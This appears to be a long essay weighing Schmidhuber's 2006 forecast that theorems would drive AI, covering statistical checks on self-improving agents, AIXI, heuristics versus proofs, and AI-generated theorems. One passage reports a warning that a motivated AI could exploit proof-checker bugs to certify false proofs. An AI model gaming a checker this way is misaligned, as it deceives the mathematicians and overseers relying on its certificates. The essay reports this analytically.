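The limit works like a budget. If the total allowed risk is δ, the k-th test may use

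$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These amounts add up to δ over an infinite series of tests. With δ = 0.05, the first test has at most a 0.025 probability of wrongly approving a change, and the tenth has at most about 0.00045. The probability of any wrong approval is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it never exceeds 0.05.

In one form of the test, an imaginary bettor starts with 1 dollar and stakes half their current money on each example where the two versions differ, winning if the candidate does better. If the candidate is no improvement, the bettor can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. To pass the first test, the bettor must reach 40 dollars, which takes ten wins in a row. The tenth test requires 2,200 dollars, or nineteen wins in a row. A candidate that loses some examples can still pass if the bettor later reaches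 the required amount.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a numerical problem in which they could calculate the true effect of every change. A system that had no confirmation test and adopted any change that looked good on eight examples made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. In a short trial with an image classifier, the method approved one update and rejected the next.

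The guarantee is a theorem, but it covers much less than Schmidhuber's. The test compares the candidate with the current version on one fixed measure. A Gödel machine must also compare rewriting now with waiting, taking all its later rewrites into account. The statistical version may adopt a small improvement that makes every later proposal worse. It also can't rewrite its own test, because the guarantee assumes a fixed test. Like the original, it may never find an improvement.

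Certifying an improvement can also take a lot of data. By the formula Wu and colleagues give for their simplest test, about 200,000 paired examples are enough to detect a gain of one percentage point on the first attempt with 80% probability. More refined tests may need fewer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates most of its agents on about 60 tasks or fewer, and its average edit changed the score by about one point, so few of its edits could have been certified.

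### AIXI as an endpoint

Some researchers now use the theory to describe where AI might be heading rather than to build AI systems. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum measured by the Legg–Hutter score. Human-level AI roughly matches a median person, superintelligence is far higher and exceeds large groups of experts, and AIXI is at the end. Because the score is continuous, they don't need exact boundaries between these levels. They use the score informally and never calculate it for a real system.

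AIXI is a method of learning that starts with no data, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method, not with a model already trained on much of the internet. To compare it with a trained model, one would have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialized system might do better on a particular benchmark. AIXI's advantage is certain only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

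Some programs approach AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. But Genewein and colleagues consider the brute-force versions impractical, because steady gains in intelligence would require computation to grow very rapidly. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length. They estimate that effective computing power, which includes better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of this would multiply it by 10 billion, but an exhaustive search could then consider programs only about 33 bits longer. They add that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, even chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently, with better prior knowledge, heuristics and learned estimates of value.

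To Genewein and colleagues, the theory suggests a general recipe: train a large predictor on very broad data, then add planning. Modern AI agents look somewhat like this, which the group takes as some support for the view that current methods could go much further. They leave open how closely the planning in today's agents matches the ideal, and describe their arguments as "neither complete nor conclusive".

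## The argument that theorems outlast heuristics

Schmidhuber's claim that AI would become a formal science depends on a short argument about which kind of research lasts. He made it in two paragraphs of the 2006 essay and repeated it almost word for word in 2010. In outline:

1. Heuristics lack staying power, because next year's better heuristic soon replaces this year's.
2. Theorems are true for ever.
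3. Mature sciences therefore prefer theorems, as the history of probability theory shows.
4. AI now has theorems about optimal general agents.
5. So theorems will increasingly drive progress in AI.

Schmidhuber valued working machines as much as theorems, and wrote that if a machine beat the best human player of Go, "success will outshine any lack of theory". But he thought that "a different breed of researchers" would drive progress in the formal era, and that some of the field's pioneers would not enjoy this.

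### Go without a theorem

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. For the 2016 version, DeepMind trained a neural network to imitate human moves in about 30 million positions, then improved it by having it play against itself. DeepMind trained another network to estimate who was winning, and a tree search used both networks to decide which continuations to examine. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), dates the first signs of the current upheaval in AI to this program.

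Theory contributed to AlphaGo. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved that a search method related to AlphaGo's picks the best move with probability approaching 1 as it takes more samples. But no theorem established that AlphaGo's networks would judge positions well, or that its search would find good moves in the time allowed for a game.

Later events fit Schmidhuber's view of heuristics. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. The lack of a guarantee also mattered. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a later superhuman program, in more than 97% of games. The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it had found a weakness in KataGo that people could also learn to exploit.

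### Lasting truth and lasting use

The argument counts a theorem as lasting if it stays true, but a heuristic as lasting only if people keep using it. Judged by use, theorems go out of date too. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. Valiant conjectured that circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, a quantity defined much like the determinant, only if their size grows faster than any polynomial in n. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved the size must be at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), while OpenAI proved a lower bound of only exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)), where Ω hides a constant factor. OpenAI's bound will always be true, but Anthropic had already released a stronger one.

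Some theorems never make a practical difference. In October 2026 OpenAI released a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in slightly less than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". If the constants are equal, the new method takes half as long as the old one only when log n reaches about 2 to the power of ten trillion, and nobody will ever multiply numbers that long. Theorists value the result because it shows that n log n was not a true limit.

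A true theorem can also mislead people about what to work on. The perceptron, an early kind of artificial neuron, fires when a weighted sum ax + by exceeds a threshold c. It cannot compute "exactly one of x and y is 1". It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so c is at least 0. It must fire when only one input is 1, so a and b both exceed c. Then a + b exceeds 2c, which is at least c, so the perceptron wrongly fires when both inputs are 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved limits of this kind for networks with a single trainable layer. Schmidhuber notes in his own history that the book temporarily discouraged research on neural networks. Its theorems remain true, but they don't apply to networks with more trainable layers.

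The universal theory has its own example in Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a property that every policy turned out to share.

Schmidhuber's evidence from probability theory is weaker than it looks. He observed that people still use old techniques with proofs of optimality, while many early heuristics now interest only historians. This compares theorems that survived with heuristics that didn't. A fair test would also count forgotten optimality proofs and heuristics that people still use. Probability theory had also been useful for centuries before Kolmogorov gave it axioms, so its history is equally an example of practice doing well without full formality.

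### Heuristics that have lasted

Researchers still train nearly every large neural network with backpropagation, which dates from the 1970s. It calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's error, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. The calculation is exact because it applies the chain rule from calculus. The heuristic part is the hope that many such steps will produce a good network, which had little theoretical support for large networks when researchers adopted the method.

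Long short-term memory (LSTM) is an even more awkward case for Schmidhuber, because he invented it with Sepp Hochreiter in the 1990s. It is a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own earlier activity back into itself as it reads a sequence. Hochreiter had shown in 1991 why earlier recurrent networks had trouble learning links between distant parts of a sequence. As the error signal travels back through the sequence, each step multiplies it by some factor. A factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.003% of the signal after 100 steps, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold. LSTM adds memory cells through which the signal can pass unchanged.

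In this case researchers used mathematics to find the fault and experiments to show that the repair worked. According to Schmidhuber, an LSTM network trained on the 30 shortest examples of a simple pattern (some number of a's, then as many b's and as many c's) could continue it correctly for lengths of 1,000 and more. Large companies later used LSTM for speech recognition and translation. As Schmidhuber's argument would predict, the Transformer replaced LSTM in most work on language after 2017, but this happened twenty years after LSTM was published rather than one.

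### A fast algorithm without a proof and a slow one with it

The history of linear programming shows that a method can work well in practice without a guarantee that it will always be fast. A typical problem is to choose how much of each product a factory should make to earn the highest profit from limited materials and labour. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the best one is at a corner. In 1947 George Dantzig devised the simplex method, which moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as profit rises. It worked very well, though nobody could prove that it was always fast. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which it visits all 2^n corners.

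Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, always finishes in polynomial time. It encloses the solution in an ellipsoid, cuts the ellipsoid in half, encloses the half containing the solution in a new ellipsoid, and repeats. With n variables, each step multiplies the volume by about e^(−1/(2n)). For 1,000 variables, each step removes only about 0.05% of the volume, so halving the ellipsoid's width in every direction takes about 1.4 million steps. The simplex method usually solves a problem with 1,000 constraints in a few thousand steps, and people kept using it in practice even though it lacked a polynomial-time guarantee.

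In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a method for linear programming that was guaranteed to run in polynomial time and was also competitive in practice. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the success of the simplex method. They proved that a version of it is fast on average when small random errors disturb the numbers in a problem, even if the original problem is a bad case like Klee and Minty's.

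Hutter search, whose additive constant is far too large for practical use, has so far repeated only the first half of this history. A proof may still lead to something useful, but the simplex method shows that people can develop useful methods without waiting for one.

### AI as an empirical science

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, gives theorems a smaller role in the field. It describes each new program as an experiment. Unlike a cell or a star, a program can be opened and inspected by its makers, so a few runs may show them why it fails. Newell and Simon thought that a science's most important findings were often loose qualitative laws. The germ theory of disease, for example, has many exceptions, but doctors learned from it what kind of cause to look for.

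Newell and Simon proposed as a law that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that stores and manipulates symbolic expressions, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They insisted that this could be false and that only empirical evidence could settle it. The success of neural networks, whose inner workings look little like symbolic expressions, has since cast doubt on whether such a system is necessary.

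They respected theory, and marvelled that Turing and the logicians of the 1930s had reached two of the deepest insights about information processing before modern computers existed. But a theorem about learning derives conclusions from assumptions about the environment, and someone still has to check whether those assumptions hold. Even Solomonoff's very broad theorem assumes a computable source, and how long the learning takes depends on how simple that source is, which is a fact about the world.

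The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton drew a different lesson from the field's record in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years, general methods that use more computation had worked best "by a large margin". Researchers kept building their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into programs because this helped during a typical project. Over a longer period, computing became so much cheaper that search and learning outperformed the handmade knowledge.

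Sutton's lesson supports the universal theory's emphasis on generality but not its emphasis on proof. Levin search is as general as a method can be, and it has an optimality theorem, but a thousand times more compute lets it consider programs only about 10 bits longer. Neural networks had no such theorem, and it took experiments to discover that they improve steadily with scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so a thousandfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 30%.

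The sharpest exchange took place in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi accepted an award at the machine-learning conference NIPS for earlier work with Benjamin Recht. Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. Alchemists made real discoveries in fields such as metallurgy and glass-making, but their theories were wrong, and he did not want systems for health care or public debate built on such a practice. He described a team whose error rate jumped from under 25% to nearly 100% after someone changed how a software library rounded numbers. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would explain why techniques work.

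Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that inventions usually precede the theory that explains them, as the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also thought that insisting on theory first had done harm, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than a decade over their lack of guarantees, even though the networks worked.

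LeCun's history is a strong objection to making guarantees a condition of progress, but it doesn't address Rahimi's complaint about brittle systems, which the blind spot in KataGo later illustrated. Rahimi's complaint also doesn't amount to Schmidhuber's position. A team that wants to know why rounding broke its network would learn more from a careful experiment than from a proof that some incomputable agent is optimal.

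### Limits and yardsticks

Schmidhuber's argument is strongest for theorems about what no method can do. No later heuristic will decide the halting problem, and Putnam's argument applies to every computable predictor anyone will ever build.

Such limits also exist for practical problems. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning points at random cuts half the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm guaranteed to average at least 87.8% of the maximum. Two years later Johan Håstad proved a limit of about 94%, which left open the possibility of a better algorithm. According to Aaronson, the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's AI proved in October 2026, implies that for a whole range of such problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than this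 family of algorithms. A fast algorithm that guaranteed 88% for Max-Cut would therefore imply P = NP, which almost no expert believes, so theorists can end their three-decade search for one.

Goemans and Williamson's method also provides a standard for judging other methods, because it calculates an upper bound on the best cut for any particular network. If the bound is 1,000 links and a heuristic finds a cut of 960, that cut is within 4% of the best possible, however the heuristic found it. Schmidhuber hoped that AIXI would be a standard for all of AI. A standard can be useful even if no one can run it as a method, but someone has to be able to measure against it. Unlike the Legg–Hutter score, the Max-Cut bound is computable and does not depend on a choice of universal machine.

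Even plain testing depends on a theorem. Suppose a classifier gets 8% of 10,000 fresh examples wrong. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 implies, with at least 95% confidence, that its true error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of this figure, provided that the test examples are a fair sample of future ones. This holds for any classifier, including one that nobody understands. Heuristic AI therefore already uses lasting mathematics, but to justify the testing of its methods rather than the methods themselves.

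Proving in advance that a network will do well on new data is much harder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, explains that bounds based on counting parameters are often vacuous for modern networks. For example, a network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 50,000 training examples, the standard bound for a finite set of hypotheses limits the gap between training error and true error to about 15, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

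Solomonoff's prior can do better. If each possible network h gets weight 2^(−K(h)), then with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where N is the number of training examples. K is incomputable, but as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out, this does no harm. The size of the stored file gives an upper limit on the network's complexity, and a larger number only makes the bound more cautious. If a network compresses to 10,000 bits, 50,000 examples limit the gap to about 0.26. This is a real use for the universal prior in mainstream machine learning, though a modest one. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) notes that the best bounds of a related kind are still much weaker than what researchers learn by holding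 back some data for a test.

### A theory of deep learning that looks like physics

A more ambitious theory of neural networks may be coming, though not the one Schmidhuber predicted. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They call the use of large models "more alchemy than science", and cite Rahimi's talk among earlier calls for something better. But they believe a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, which would predict averages and other coarse quantities during training, as physics does for a gas.

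In one of their examples, the error is ½λw², where λ measures how sharply the error curves, so a training step with learning rate η multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5 and w shrinks toward the minimum. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5 and w swings back and forth ever more widely. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, or 20 in this case. In experiments that used the whole dataset at each step, the sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η and hovered there, although one would expect sensible training to stay well below that boundary. Researchers later worked out that training does not diverge because the swings push the network toward regions where the error curves less. Equations based on this explanation closely match the paths of real networks.

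Another result makes large networks cheaper to tune. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at each size, which is expensive for the largest models. A theoretical study of infinitely wide networks led to μP, a way of scaling the settings that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant. Engineers can then tune a small network and use the same learning rate for a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind μP does not fully explain why it works so well at realistic sizes. No one can yet predict the exponents in the scaling laws from the data and the design of the network, either.

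They prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to rigorous worst-case bounds, and expect the subject to develop like a science rather than a branch of mathematics. If they are right, AI will have a mathematical theory that experiments can refute. Such a theory would answer Rahimi and fit Newell and Simon's account better than Schmidhuber's. One of their open questions still leads back to Solomonoff, namely whether training implicitly favours simple functions and whether Kolmogorov complexity is the right measure of that simplicity.

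### When systems built by trial prove theorems

In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI could help an expert stuck on a proof but almost certainly couldn't write a whole good research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and related fields, including the Unique Games proof. In November, Anthropic's models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

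Schmidhuber had distinguished building a machine that works from proving a theorem. These systems are working machines that prove theorems. Their developers built them largely by trial and error, with no theorem guaranteeing that they would find proofs. They didn't need that guarantee because a checker can test each proof the systems produce. Levin search similarly accepts candidates from any source and tests them. Gödel-style logic is therefore central to the newest AI mathematics, but it is used to check the output rather than to design the machine.

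The proof checker has to be trustworthy. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such bugs. But mathematicians had not had to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

People may not understand a proof even when it is correct. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for many years. She could not read the paper without an AI's help, and she described its central construction as "some alien craziness". She suspected that a more natural proof might exist. Earlier results had been easier to understand. When OpenAI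 announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, outside mathematicians had already checked the argument and written a companion paper to explain it. According to Quanta Magazine, people substantially improved on the result within weeks.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." Thurston added that theorems by themselves are not the product. Bessis, a former mathematician, gives an example of how credit for theorems can work against understanding. He once announced a result on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof, and because he had already claimed the result, nobody else had an incentive to write it out either. Competition with AI adds to the pressure to claim credit. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof,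 Researchers Raced* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone of their own because of rumours about the AI proof.

Theoretical computer science clearly prefers theorems, so its response to AI bears directly on Schmidhuber's argument. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and its published list for 2027 has 1,665. *Explaining the New Policies*, which gives the committee's reasons for changing STOC's rules, says that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares. The committee feared a flood of papers, more mediocre ones, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

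The STOC committee limited each author to five submissions and required a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. The committee calls the rules experiments and still judges mainly the paper, but a correct and important theorem is no longer enough for acceptance. The field had preferred theorems partly because a person who proved one usually understood something new, whereas people can now use AI to produce a proof without gaining that understanding.

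Easily produced proofs could still help make AI a formal science, and might even shorten the search that a Gödel machine or Hutter search has to carry out. But someone first has to state what the proof should establish, and a faster prover doesn't supply that statement. Aaronson observes that AI has overtaken the people who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems". The Riemann hypothesis takes a line or two to state, but nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a language model to give good advice.

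### The forecasts of 2006

Schmidhuber's essay looked ahead to 2031, and four fifths of that period had passed by December 2026. He expected computers to keep getting about 1,000 times faster per decade. The leading supercomputer of November 2006, BlueGene/L, performed about 2.8 × 10^14 calculations per second on the standard test. El Capitan, the leader in November 2025, performed about 1.8 × 10^18. Speed therefore grew about 6,400 times in 19 years, or about 100 times per decade, whereas his rate would have given growth of 500,000 times over the same 19 years.

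Progress per euro, his measure of the earlier trend, was slower still. A top consumer graphics card delivered about 0.35 trillion calculations per second for 600 dollars in 2006, and about 105 trillion for 2,000 dollars in 2025. At the same numerical precision, performance per dollar rose only about 90-fold.

His comparisons with the brain have been more accurate. He cited estimates that the supercomputers of 2006 had 1% of a brain's raw power, which puts a brain at about 2.8 × 10^16 calculations per second. China's Tianhe-2 passed that in 2013, two years before the date he gave in his companion paper. He predicted that supercomputers would have 10,000 "brain powers" in 2031. El Capitan has about 64. In 2025, companies reached clusters of 200,000 AI chips. Such a cluster nominally has 7,000 brain powers, but only when counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use. Companies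 reached that figure largely by buying far more chips, rather than by each chip becoming a thousand times faster per decade.

Schmidhuber also expected theory and practice to converge and produce "rather general" problem solvers, better than most if not all people in many fields of commercial interest. He called this prediction trivial because so many experts would agree with it. Such problem solvers now exist in the form of language models, which write code, translate and solve mathematical problems better than most people can, and companies pay for all three. But the convergence he expected to produce them has hardly begun, since Simon and colleagues still find theory marginal to everyday practice.

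He was right that the future lay in learning from sequences, but wrong about which networks would succeed. He expected recurrent networks to succeed because methods that use a fixed window of past inputs fail when something important lies outside it, and large windows would need too many adjustable parameters. He described the second problem correctly, but transformers, which do use a fixed window, avoid it through engineering. They apply the same weights at every position, so a longer window needs few or no extra parameters.

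His account of the years before 2006 already contained a rival explanation of progress. He wrote that there had been few obvious breakthroughs in algorithms, that hardware had mattered more, and that a fast computer running a fairly standard program had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Sutton's essay generalizes this observation, which fits the systems of 2026 better than the argument about theorems does.

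Schmidhuber posed his boldest forecast as a question, asking whether practical variants of the Gödel machine would start a runaway process of self-improvement 100 years after Gödel's paper. The date came from a list of historical revolutions in which each interval was half as long as the one before, converging around 2040. He also mocked this method, writing that a historian in 1525 could have used the printing press, the European rediscovery of America and the Reformation to conclude that history would converge around 1540.

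By December 2026, no one had built a practical machine that requires a proof before it rewrites itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives rely on tests instead. The date may still turn out to be roughly right, or even too late. In November 2026, Aaronson reported that many of the smartest people he knew expected recursive self-improvement within 12 to 18 months. If they are right, self-improvement will probably begin with systems that accept a change because it did well in tests.
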